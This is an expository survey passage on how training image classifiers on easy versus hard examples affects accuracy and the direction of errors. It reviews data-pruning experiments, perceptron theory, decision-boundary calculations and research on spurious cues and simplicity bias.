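Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, scored colour photographs by their loss early in training, averaged over ten runs, so a low score means an easy photograph. The easiest photographs of a class looked alike, while the hardest were varied. Both groups were largely the same across different network designs, but the scores depended on when the loss was measured. On CIFAR-10, only 17–28% of the images in the hardest tenth early in training were also in the hardest tenth at the end, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

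They then removed photographs from the training set, choosing mainly easy ones, mainly hard ones or a random selection. On CIFAR-10, removing hard photographs lowered accuracy the most. Removing easy ones had little effect at first, but accuracy fell sharply once too many were gone. The best method was to remove easy photographs a tenth of the dataset at a time and recompute the scores after each round. On ImageNet, with 30% of the images removed, this method beat random removal by about 1.1 percentage points, equivalent to adding roughly 100,000 photographs.

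The proposed explanation is that most classes have one predominant appearance. If most of the dogs in a dataset are white, they all push the network's weights in the same direction, so the network learns them first and the few black dogs later. Some of the white dogs are redundant and can be removed from the training set. But most dogs in the test set are also white, so a network that never learns to recognize white dogs does badly.

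For the same reason, the experiment provides only limited evidence about transfer from easy to hard examples. Kishida and Nakayama tested on the ordinary test set, with its majority of white dogs, and didn't report accuracy on the hard photographs separately. Removing hard training examples may well have reduced accuracy mostly on hard test examples, as it did on MNIST, but overall accuracy can't confirm that.

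### Easy ImageNet and Hard ImageNet

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, made an easy and a hard dataset from ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 eight times, stopped each run when it classified half of the training images correctly, and counted how many runs got each image wrong. All eight runs were right on 252,186 of the 1.28 million images, about 50 times as many as expected by chance. "Easy ImageNet" consists of 550,000 images that at most three runs got wrong, and "Hard ImageNet" of 550,000 that at least five got wrong. They set aside 50,000 images from each dataset for testing.

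A ResNet-50 trained on Easy ImageNet got 71% of the easy test images right, while one trained on Hard ImageNet got only 17% of them right. The 17% measures transfer from hard images to easy ones, so it is not evidence that classifiers trained on easy images fail on hard ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski give no figure for that case.

The result does show that the MNIST finding isn't general. On MNIST, a network trained only on hard examples recognised more than half of the easy ones. In this experiment, a network trained only on hard examples learned less than a quarter of what one trained on easy examples did.

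The way the hard images were selected may be part of the reason. Mislabeled images end up among them. Sorting by mistakes also tends to separate look-alike images by their labels, as with the blurred cat and dog described earlier, so a network trained on the hard half can learn the wrong label for images in the easy half. Chatterjee and Zielinski also did not balance the classes when they drew the images, so some classes that are common in the easy test set may have been rare in the hard training set.

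Their explanation, which resembles the one about white dogs, is that easy examples have more in common with one another. They also trained the network AlexNet on one image at a time, using 500 of the easiest and 500 of the hardest. It needed about 43 steps to learn an easy image and 41 to learn a hard one, and the difference was not significant. At least by this measure, then, an image is hard because of how it relates to the rest of the training set.

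### Larger and pretrained models since 2025

No one seems to have repeated the full cross-training experiment on a large or pretrained vision model, though several recent studies come close. The clearest results on easy-to-hard transfer still come from small networks and small images.

Liu, Yin and Han (2026), in *Useful to Whom?*, trained networks from scratch on either the easiest images of each class or a selection that covers the variety within the class. With 40 low-resolution images per class, a ResNet-18 reached 27.1% accuracy when trained on the easy images and 23.3% when trained on the varied ones. With 130 per class, it reached 42.7% and 48.0% respectively. A small vision transformer was more accurate with the varied selection at every size they tried. Training only on easy images can therefore work better when data is very scarce, but these are again overall accuracies, with no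 separate test on hard images.

The closest study of a pretrained model is by Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, who fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text. They had it answer eight times for each training photograph and called a photograph easy if all eight answers were right and hard if all were wrong. They then trained separate copies on equal numbers of each. Besides ordinary ImageNet photographs, they tested on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions. The results for the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, were:

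| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a short warm-up | 78.3% | 41.1% | 57.3% |
| Easy only | 79.2% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| Hard only | 85.3% | 34.9% | 43.3% |

In this experiment, fine-tuning on hard examples hurt the model's performance on difficult photographs a lot, but fine-tuning on easy ones didn't hurt it. This doesn't contradict the MNIST result, because the model had already seen a vast range of images before fine-tuning. It also already classified the easy photographs correctly every time, so it had little to learn from them. It still did far worse on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. Lu and colleagues didn't sort the test images by the measure they used for the training images, so ImageNet-A is hard in a different sense.

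Experiments on smaller networks gave similar results. Ciceri and colleagues found that removing stragglers raised the error on clean digits but lowered it on very noisy ones. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, found that networks trained on easy images better withstood small malicious changes to easy images. Hard training examples can evidently help with one kind of hard test example and hurt with another.

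A fair test of easy examples has to include some from every class. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, gave Qwen2.5-VL labelled photographs of birds in its prompt, without any training, and asked it to name a new bird. Its accuracy was 46.1% when the examples came only from photographs it had previously got right (easy) and 80.3% when they came only from those it had got wrong (hard). However, 77 of the 200 species had no easy examples. Among species with at least four examples of each kind, accuracy was higher with easy examples (92.4%) than with hard ones (83.3%). The overall deficit came from the species with no easy examples.

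### Where the errors go

All these experiments measure how much accuracy a classifier loses, and most measure nothing else. An accuracy of 15% on hard digits doesn't show whether the errors were scattered or whether the network labeled nearly every hard 4 as a 9. Pukowski and Lu also computed precision, recall and their combination, the F1 score, but found that these closely followed accuracy, and they published no confusion matrix.

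Zhao and Yu come closest to filling this gap. They tested a model on one set of bird photographs, with no examples in the prompt, and listed the pair of true and predicted species for each error. They then compared this list with the model's errors on new photographs. Of the new errors, 94.2% repeated a pair on the list, though the list could have contained at most about 12% of the 39,800 possible pairs. The 100 most frequent pairs accounted for 45.5% of the new errors. The model's training was not restricted to easy birds, so this is evidence that it repeatedly mistakes particular species for particular others on difficult images, but not that easy training data causes these errors.

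## How leaving out hard examples changes the decision boundary

The experiments on digits and photographs measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on hard examples, but not which way its decision boundary moves. For two classes and a single feature, we can calculate the direction exactly using simple probability theory. It depends more on the rule a developer uses to leave out hard examples than on how many they leave out.

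### An example with one feature

Suppose the only feature is muzzle length x, on a scale where dogs average +1 and cats average −1. Within each class, x has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of "dog", which is the logarithm of the probability of "dog" divided by the probability of "cat":

log [P(dog | x) / P(cat | x)] = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

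An animal at x = 0.25 is therefore a dog with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. The best boundary is at 0, where dogs and cats are equally likely. It still mislabels 15.9% of each class because the two overlap.

In this example, an animal is "hard" if it is less than 1 away from the best possible boundary. That boundary mislabels 4.4% of the easy animals and 28.5% of the hard ones. So a large gap between easy and hard accuracy doesn't prove that the training set was at fault, since even the best possible boundary produces one.

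Now suppose that the developer keeps only some of the animals for training. Let s_dog(x) be the probability that a dog with muzzle length x stays in the training set, and s_cat(x) the same for a cat. By Bayes' rule again, the log-odds among the remaining animals are

2x + log [s_dog(x) / s_cat(x)].

The second term is the distortion that the selection introduces.

### Leaving out animals by muzzle length alone

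Suppose the developer keeps only the dogs and cats with muzzle lengths below −1 or above 1. About 52% of each class remains. At any muzzle length, dogs and cats have the same chance of being kept, so the second term is zero and the log-odds are still 2x. Only the mix of inputs has changed, which makes this covariate shift.

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds have the form a + bx. It is fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a and b that make the training labels most probable. The model is "correctly specified" here because the true log-odds have this form, with a = 0 and b = 2. With enough data, the fit recovers these values and places the boundary at 0, even though the training set contains no animals near 0.

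*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof. The log-loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. At any single muzzle length, the true probabilities have the lowest expected log-loss, so they also have the lowest average over any collection of muzzle lengths, easy or hard. The result goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is optimal for a correctly specified model as the amount of data grows.

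Leaving out the hard animals does make the estimated boundary less precise. The information one label gives about the boundary's position is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "dog". This is 0.25 at x = 0 but only 0.018 at x = 2, where nearly every animal is a dog and the label is easy to predict. Averaged over the two groups, a hard animal provides about 4.7 times as much information as an easy one. A developer with only easy animals needs about 2.8 times as many animals to locate the boundary as precisely as with an ordinary sample. A more sophisticated method would not avoid this loss. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, no algorithm has a better worst-case error rate than plain maximum likelihood.

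All of this fails if the model cannot represent the true log-odds. As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains, maximum likelihood then finds the best model for the training inputs, which can be very different from the best one for the test inputs. For example, if a straight line is fitted to y = x² with training inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the least-squares line is 3x − 13/6. It is never off by more than 0.17 in that range, but at x = 0 it predicts −2.17 instead of 0.

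A classifier can fail in the same way. Suppose the log-odds that an animal is a dog are 2x for the easy animals but bend for the hard ones in between, so that they cross zero at 0.5 instead of 0. A straight-line model fits the easy animals perfectly and puts the boundary at 0. It labels every animal between 0 and 0.5 "dog", though most of them are cats. Compared with a boundary at 0.5, all the additional errors are cats labelled as dogs, and no amount of easy data would reveal them.

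For over-constrained models like this one, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends giving more weight to the training examples that best represent the test data. This works when the training set has only a few hard examples, but not when it has none. A more flexible model would not help either, because many different curves fit the easy animals equally well but differ in the middle.

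### Leaving out animals by their label

Suppose instead that the developer drops every dog below 0 and every cat above 0, perhaps believing they are mislabelled. This removes 15.9% of each class. Above 0, the developer keeps every dog and no cats, so the second term in the formula is infinite. At x = 0.25, dogs make up 62% of the animals before the removal and 100% after it.

A boundary at 0 now separates the training set without error. Statisticians call such data separable, and logistic regression has no finite best slope for it, because raising the slope b makes every training label more probable. The animal at 0.25 has a predicted probability of 0.62 at the true slope of 2, 0.993 at a slope of 20, and 0.99995 at a slope of 40.

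In practice the slope depends on how long training lasts. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that on separable data the weights grow without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Stopping early or penalising large weights keeps the slope finite, but there is no reason to expect it to end up near 2.

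Because the developer filtered both classes the same way, the boundary stays near 0 and the classifier still mislabels about 15.9% of new dogs and cats. But its outputs no longer indicate which labels are uncertain. For animals at 0.25, it assigns its label a probability near 1, yet 38% of those labels are wrong. If the developer also filters the test set the same way, the classifier scores 100% on it, which hides the overconfidence.

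A milder filter that leaves one in ten of the animals on the wrong side in the training set still raises the log-odds above 0 by log 10, or about 2.3. The probability at 0.25 then rises from 0.62 to 0.94.

Selecting by stragglers, EL2N or the area under the margin works this way because all three use the label. Selecting by confidence or energy is closer to selecting by muzzle length alone, at least if the network that computes them was not trained on the same examples.

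### Leaving out more of one class than of the other

Suppose the dog photographs come from a collection without pugs or other short-muzzled breeds. The training set contains only dogs above 1 (half of all dogs) and cats below 0 (84% of all cats).

There are no training examples between 0 and 1, so any boundary in that gap separates the training set perfectly. The training procedure determines which one the classifier learns. On new animals, a boundary at 0 mislabels 15.9% of each class, while one at 1 mislabels half of the dogs and only 2.3% of the cats.

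Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data tends towards the largest-margin solution, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because an example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score margin grows. If the nearest examples have a score margin of 10 and the others have 20, each of the nearest has about 22,000 times as much influence as each of the others. Eventually only the nearest examples determine the boundary, however many others there are. With plenty of data, the nearest dog is at 1 and the nearest cat is at 0, so the boundary tends to 0.5.

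The theorem is about boundaries that pass through the origin. To let the boundary move, a developer adds a constant feature with its own weight, the intercept a. Gradient descent then tends to the solution that minimizes b² + a² while giving every example a score margin of at least 1, whereas the usual largest-margin solution minimizes only b² under the same constraint. For these dogs and cats, both solutions have b = 2 and a = −1, which puts the boundary at −a/b = 0.5. But if the nearest dog were at 1 and the nearest cat at −9, the largest-margin boundary would be halfway between them, at −4, while gradient descent would tend to a boundary at −1.

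The table compares the selection rules for a logistic model with unlimited data and training. Hard animals are again those less than 1 from zero.

| Animals in the training set | Boundary | Errors on all dogs | Errors on all cats | Errors on hard dogs | Errors on hard cats | Predicted probability of "dog" at 0.25 (true value 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0.62 |
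| Below −1 or above 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0.62 |
| Dogs above 0, cats below 0 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 28.5% | 28.5% | near 1 |
| Dogs above 1, cats below 0 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 59.9% | 9.2% | near 0 |

Leaving the short-muzzled dogs out of the training set raises the average error only from 15.9% to 18.8%, but it makes dogs more than four times as likely as cats to be mislabeled. Among the hard animals, the classifier mislabels most of the dogs and few of the cats.

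The average error changes so little because dogs and cats are equally common near 0. Moving the boundary a small distance d to the right raises the dogs' error rate by about 0.24d and lowers the cats' by about the same amount. The gap between the classes grows in proportion to d, but the average error rises only in proportion to d². A shift of 0.1 opens a gap of 4.8 percentage points and raises the average by about 0.1 points.

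The figure of 0.5 may not hold exactly for real networks. The distance to the largest-margin solution shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so ordinary training may stop well before reaching it, and until then the numbers of dogs and cats also affect the boundary. Soudry and colleagues point out that other training procedures, such as Adam, have different biases. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result holds for a large family of losses that includes the logistic one, and for linear networks of any depth, but not for losses that fall off more slowly with the margin. None of this covers a full network that learns its own features. Such a network must still place a boundary somewhere in the gap, and there is no reason to expect it to be the best one.

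### Many features: the teacher–student perceptron

When a classifier uses thousands of features instead of one, the difficulty is finding the direction in which the classes differ, rather than a point on a line. Leaving out hard examples can sometimes help. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out when it helps for the perceptron, a linear classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features.

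In their model, a "teacher" perceptron with N random weights labels P inputs, each made of N independent, normally distributed features. A "student" perceptron is trained to recover the teacher's weights from these examples. Its test error is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° means 10% error.

The researchers briefly train a "probe" perceptron on all the examples, then rank the examples by their margin from the probe's boundary, counting small margins as hard and large ones as easy. They keep a fraction f of the examples from one end of the ranking and train a new student on those examples until it reaches the largest-margin solution.

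The teacher's labels contain no noise, its boundary passes through the origin, and examples are selected the same way on both sides of it. The theory therefore doesn't cover a training set that leaves out hard examples from only one class, such as one without pugs. It predicts how many errors the student makes, but not which class the student mistakes for the other. The later theories described below have the same limitation.

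Whether a student does better with easy or hard examples depends on P/N, the number of examples per weight. When data is scarce, the easy examples are better, and keeping the hardest ones is worse than keeping a random selection of the same size. When data is plentiful, keeping the hard examples is much better than keeping a random selection.

A rough calculation explains the scarce case. When there are far more features than examples, the student does little more than average the inputs, after flipping the sign of those with the label −1. Each example contributes its distance from the teacher's boundary in the right direction, plus noise of length about √N in all the other directions. After averaging n examples, the ratio of useful signal to noise is about

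(average distance from the boundary) × √(n/N).

The average distance is 0.80 for all examples, 1.22 for the easiest 54% and 0.35 for the hardest 54%. With 100 times as many features as examples, the student's error is about 47.5% when trained on all examples, 47.1% when trained on only the easy ones and 49.2% when trained on only the hard ones. Training on the easy examples gives the lowest error because their larger distances more than make up for their smaller number. But the improvement over using all examples is only about 0.4 percentage points, and all three students are barely better than chance.

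When data is plentiful, the student already has roughly the right direction. It would almost always classify another easy example correctly, so it learns nothing from it. Only examples near the boundary can still correct the student's angle. Randomly chosen examples therefore become less and less informative, and the error falls only in inverse proportion to their number. Sorscher and colleagues found that the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided the developer selects an ever smaller fraction from an ever larger pool. If the fraction is fixed, the error eventually falls at the slower rate again. With an intermediate amount of data, the best examples to keep are of medium difficulty.

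All this assumes a good probe. If the probe's weights are at an angle to the teacher's, examples near the probe's boundary can be far from the true boundary. At an angle of 10°, keeping less than 24% of the data has no long-run benefit, and at 20° the limit is 46%.

### Tests on photographs

Sorscher and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on parts of CIFAR-10, measuring difficulty with EL2N. Again, the best examples to keep switched from easy to hard as the initial dataset grew. They suggest that earlier studies, including those of Toneva and colleagues and Paul and colleagues, missed this switch because they started from large datasets.

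On ImageNet the benefit of hard examples was modest. One of the best measures was a memorisation score, which is how much including an image in the training set raises the network's chance of classifying it correctly. A ResNet-50 trained on the hardest 60% of images by this score had the right class among its top five predictions 89.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for a random 60% and 90.8% for the full dataset.

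More relevant to easy-to-hard transfer is a test on 17 sets of images with distortions or changes of style. For this the researchers ranked the ImageNet training images without using labels, by how far each was from the nearest cluster of similar images, and dropped up to half of them from either end. Average accuracy over the 17 sets was:

| Share of images dropped | Easy images dropped | Hard images dropped |
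|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| 30% | 57.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 49.8% |

Removing the hard half of the training set lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, almost four times as much as removing the easy half. The smaller drop, 2.2 points, may mean little, since another ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet with different software, scored 55.9%. The larger drop is harder to dismiss, but networks trained without the hard images also did much worse on ordinary images, so the drop isn't specific to unusual ones. These figures are averages, so they don't show how the errors were distributed among classes.

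There is some sign that the missing-pugs problem occurs in real datasets. On ImageNet, every measure Sorscher and colleagues tried, except random selection, removed far more images from some classes than from others, whether they dropped the easiest or the hardest images. They had to guarantee each class a minimum number of images to avoid losing accuracy.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

The perceptron theory assumes that every label is correct. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) dropped this assumption in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*. In their model, the training labels come from a "generator" whose boundary may be tilted relative to the true one. Its wrong labels lie in the wedge between the two boundaries, so they are most common among hard examples. They proved that it is best to keep the hardest examples if the generator is accurate, and the easiest if it isn't. This result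 assumes abundant data, an accurate ranking of difficulty and a fixed share of examples to keep.

They tested this on ImageNet, using one network both to label the images and to select them. Keeping the easy images worked better when that network had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. This agrees with the theory, but a network with more training data produces both better labels and a better ranking, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. In simulations that compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random selection, using all the data gave the lowest error, except when data was abundant and the labels were accurate.

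Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, looked for the best possible set of examples to keep, instead of comparing a few strategies. The student in this analysis minimises the squared difference between its score and the label. With many more features than examples and a perfect ranking, the best choice is to keep the easiest 54%, the figure used in the calculation above. If the ranking is uninformative, the best choice is to keep everything.

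With many more examples (P) than features (N), the student does best by keeping only about 2N examples, all from two thin bands on either side of the boundary, close to it but not right at it. Its error is then about 0.23 · N/P, whereas with all the data it shrinks only as √(N/P). For 40 features and 4,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% with the full dataset and 0.23% with the best 80 examples. Keeping the hardest examples, including those right at the boundary, is slightly worse, at 0.27%. Dohmatob takes this as a correction to the earlier claim that the very hardest examples are optimal.

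The tenfold improvement requires noise-free labels and a ranking of examples by distance from the true boundary, which a developer doesn't have before training a classifier. It also depends on the squared loss, which gives the same penalty to scores of 3 and −1 for a dog labeled +1, although only the score of −1 is a mistake. Easy examples with large scores therefore pull the boundary away from its best position, and leaving them out prevents this. The largest-margin student of Sorscher and colleagues doesn't have this problem, and its error already shrinks in proportion to N/P when it trains on all the data.

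## Cues that easy examples share and hard examples lack

An argument about cues predicts the direction of a classifier's errors, which the perceptron theories leave open. A cue is any property of the input that helps to guess the class, such as an animal's shape or the grass behind it. A spurious cue goes with a class in the training data but does not define it. The argument has five steps:

1. Easy examples carry several cues that point to the same class.
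2. Any one of these cues is enough to fit the training labels.
3. Training favours cues that are simple, strong and quick to learn.
4. Hard examples lack the favoured cue, or carry one that belongs to another class.
5. The classifier's errors therefore follow the cue.

The best evidence for this comes from artificial images. In ordinary photographs the argument explains some errors well, but probably not most of them.

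### A worked example with two cues

Suppose people name the animal in each of a set of cat and dog photographs, and the photographs they label fastest count as easy. Every cat in the easy photographs is on a sofa, and every dog is on grass. In 60% of the hard photographs, the cat is on grass or the dog is on a sofa. The animal's shape is recognisable in every photograph, easy or hard.

Let a classifier's score be the sum of a background contribution and a shape contribution, each positive for "dog" and negative for "cat". On easy photographs the two contributions have the same sign, so the size of the score is the sum of their sizes. That sum is 5 for all four classifiers below, so any given easy photograph gets the same score from each of them.

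| Classifier | Size of background contribution | Size of shape contribution | Accuracy on hard photographs | Probability of the correct class when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 5 | 0 | 40% | 0.007 |
| Mixed, mostly background | 4 | 1 | 40% | 0.047 |
| Mixed, mostly shape | 1 | 4 | 100% | 0.953 |
| Shape only | 0 | 5 | 100% | 0.993 |

Testing on easy photographs cannot distinguish these classifiers, however many photographs are used. The second uses both cues but makes exactly the same mistakes as the first. A classifier that uses both cues scores above 40% but below 100% on the hard photographs only if the balance between the cues varies from one photograph to another, for instance because the animal is smaller in some. If the shape outweighs the background in a share q of the photographs where the two conflict, accuracy on the hard photographs is 40% + 60%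 · q, or 70% when q is one half.

The errors can also affect one class more than the other. Suppose that in 100 hard photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, 90 cats are on grass and 30 dogs are on sofas. The cues still conflict in 60% of the photographs and the background-only classifier is still 40% accurate, but it labels 90 cats "dog" and only 30 dogs "cat".

### Redundant cues in real photographs

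Photographs seem to contain redundant cues. A classifier can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, an example from *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022). In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call images with several sufficient features "multi-view" and images that lack some of them "single-view".

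In one thought experiment, each class has two features. 80% of the images are multi-view, showing both features, and 20% are single-view, showing only one. Suppose the network learns only one feature per class. That feature is enough to classify all the multi-view images and half of the single-view ones, or 90% in total, and the network memorises the remaining 10% without learning the other feature. The learned feature is present in only half of new single-view images.

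Allen-Zhu and Li also trained ten ResNet-34 networks independently and found that they relied on different parts of car photographs. This supports the idea of redundant cues, but redundancy alone does not explain errors that recur across training runs. If several cues are about equally easy to learn, which one a network learns depends on chance, and retrained copies fail on different hard images. For the same errors to recur, one cue must have a clear advantage in every run.

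Easy photographs of a class also share features beyond those that define it. Kishida and Nakayama ranked horse photographs by their loss early in training, then averaged 500 easy ones and 500 hard ones separately. The average of the hard photographs was closer to a uniform blur, so the easy ones were more alike in layout and colour. This does not show that any one of the shared properties would be enough to recognise a horse.

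### Why training favours one cue

Part of the advantage comes from a cue's strength. Suppose the background feature in the two-cue example takes the values 2 and −2, and the shape feature takes the values 1 and −1. Starting from zero, gradient descent on a linear classifier raises the background's weight twice as fast as the shape's, so the background's contribution, its weight times its feature, is four times as large. This is the second classifier in the table, so being twice as strong is enough for the background to decide every case where the cues conflict.

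In this example, a cue's contribution grows with the square of its strength, as variance does. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) measured variance in Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits in which the colour usually matches the label. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the images, a large share for a feature with only two values.

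The number of examples that share a cue also affects how quickly a model learns it. Chatterjee and Zielinski constructed four training examples, each with one feature of its own and one that all four shared. In a linear model, the gradient for the shared feature's weight was four times as large as for each of the others. Adding a second layer made the gap grow exponentially at first, because the gradient in each layer is proportional to the weight in the other.

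Once a classifier has learned one cue, it learns the others more slowly, because an example's influence on the weights shrinks as its margin grows. When the background alone contributes 5 to a photograph's score, the classifier learns about shape from that photograph 75 times more slowly than at the start of training.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave this effect a formal definition. Feature i "starves" feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j:

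dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j is the final response to feature j. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when their learning is coupled. The proof covers very wide networks with two classes and a small amount of coupling.

They then tested the idea on Colored MNIST. The colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Random label noise limited even a perfect reader of the digits to 75% accuracy. An ordinary network reached 23.7% on the test set, while one trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. Adding a penalty on large output scores raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 68.4%.

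The penalised network still used colour. On blank coloured images, it and the ordinary network both got 9.4% right, as expected if both followed the colour. The penalised network had also learned the digits' shapes, and was less confident in its answers about colour. However, the researchers tuned the penalty on the test images, so 68.4% overstates what a developer could expect without access to hard examples.

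### The preference for simple cues

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions even when more complex ones would fit equally well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how simple a feature is by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it.

They also joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four network designs learned to classify these collages perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the test images had practically no effect on their scores, while shuffling the digits reduced the scores to chance. Yet one of the designs reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

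The preference for simple features persisted in synthetic data where one simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones allowed 100%. Small networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right, although the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature. A network can therefore favour a cue that does not fit every training label. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later gave a general definition of the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

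It is less clear what makes a cue simple for a network. Handwritten 0s look much alike, while cars differ in colour, angle and background. The digits may have an advantage because they vary less from example to example, as Chatterjee and Zielinski's account would suggest, and not because their boundary has fewer pieces. The collages don't show which explanation is right.

### Errors that follow the cue

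The collages of Shah and colleagues had only two classes, so they can't show much about the direction of errors. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) used four classes. In the training images, the digit 1 always appeared with a photograph of a car or a cat, and another digit always appeared with a truck or a dog. The label depended only on the photograph. In the test images, any digit could appear with any photograph.

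The network labelled 99.7% of the test images containing a 1 either "car" or "cat". Within this group, it labelled 99% of the dogs "cat". Its overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone, but it still distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time. Both cues helped determine the direction of the errors, because the digit narrowed the choice to two classes and the network used the photograph to choose between them.

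Retraining the last layer on images without the coupling raised accuracy only to 68%. The features that reached this layer probably lacked some of the information needed to separate cats from dogs.

A more natural example comes from Pezeshki and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 to classify hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training photographs showed blond men. The network was 94.6% accurate overall but got only 40.4% of the blond men right, labelling the rest dark-haired. A variant of the researchers' penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%. However, they tuned that variant separately for each hair colour, so the gain may partly come from moving the boundary towards "blond" and not from learning additional cues.

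### What later work has confirmed and revised

Yunis (2026) repeated the collage experiment in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Swapping the digits raised a small network's error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs changed almost nothing. A newer training procedure, Muon, did not help, although it gives relatively more weight to less prominent features.

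Yunis then retrained the network many times, each time blocking the three strongest directions that earlier rounds had found in each weight matrix. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 70%. The network could evidently learn to use the photographs, but only after it had lost much of its access to the digits. Its error on ordinary test images also rose. In larger image classifiers, the method did little better than retraining from different starting weights.

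*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also found a preference for one cue in similar collages when the network used ReLU, the standard activation function (the function applied to each unit's output). Other activation functions steered the network towards particular cues but did not completely remove the problem. The preference therefore depends on the network's design as well as on gradient descent.

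The biggest revision concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The cost of using a cue is

L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule is imperfect. A complex but accurate cue becomes cheaper than a simple one when

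N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, using a mixture of cues near the switching point, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change.

In the cats and dogs example, suppose that describing the shape rule takes 1,500 more bits than describing the background rule. If 10% of the training photographs are hard, the background is wrong for 6% of all the photographs, which adds 0.33 bits per label. By the formula, the classifier then switches to shape at about 4,600 photographs. If only 1% are hard, it switches at about 28,000. If all are easy, the two rules fit equally well, the denominator is zero and the classifier never switches, so more data helps only if it includes examples in which the cues disagree.

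### Confident errors and scattered errors

Outside artificial datasets, researchers rarely know which cues a network uses. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, looked for indirect signs in the answers of an ensemble. They averaged the softmax probabilities of M separately trained ResNets to get p_t,j(x), the ensemble's probability of class j for image x at epoch t. Their "confusion score" is the entropy of these probabilities, averaged over T epochs:

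s(x) = (1/T) Σ_t [ −Σ_j p_t,j(x) · log p_t,j(x) ].

The score doesn't use the label. It is 0 if all the networks are always certain of the same class, 0.69 if the probability is split evenly between two classes, and 2.3 if it is spread evenly over ten. The researchers applied it to CIFAR-10 and three other test sets with the same classes:

| Test set | Average confusion score | Average accuracy at epoch 100 |
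|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

Şimşek and colleagues distinguish two kinds of spurious cue. One kind, the class-specific cue, occurs with one wrong class much more than with any other. When a plane has no visible wings and the background is sea, the networks agree on the label "ship". They also label birds with spread wings against a blue sky "plane", and dogs with pointed ears "cat". These images have low confusion scores, and the errors are confident and repeat across networks. The misclassified birds match those that Baldock and colleagues found using prediction depth.

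A weak spurious cue occurs with several classes. Cars, ships, birds and deer all appear against white backgrounds in the training set, so a white background is not strong evidence for any one of them. Images with such cues tend to have high scores, and the networks classify them differently from one another. Combining several ResNets also improved accuracy the most on these images.

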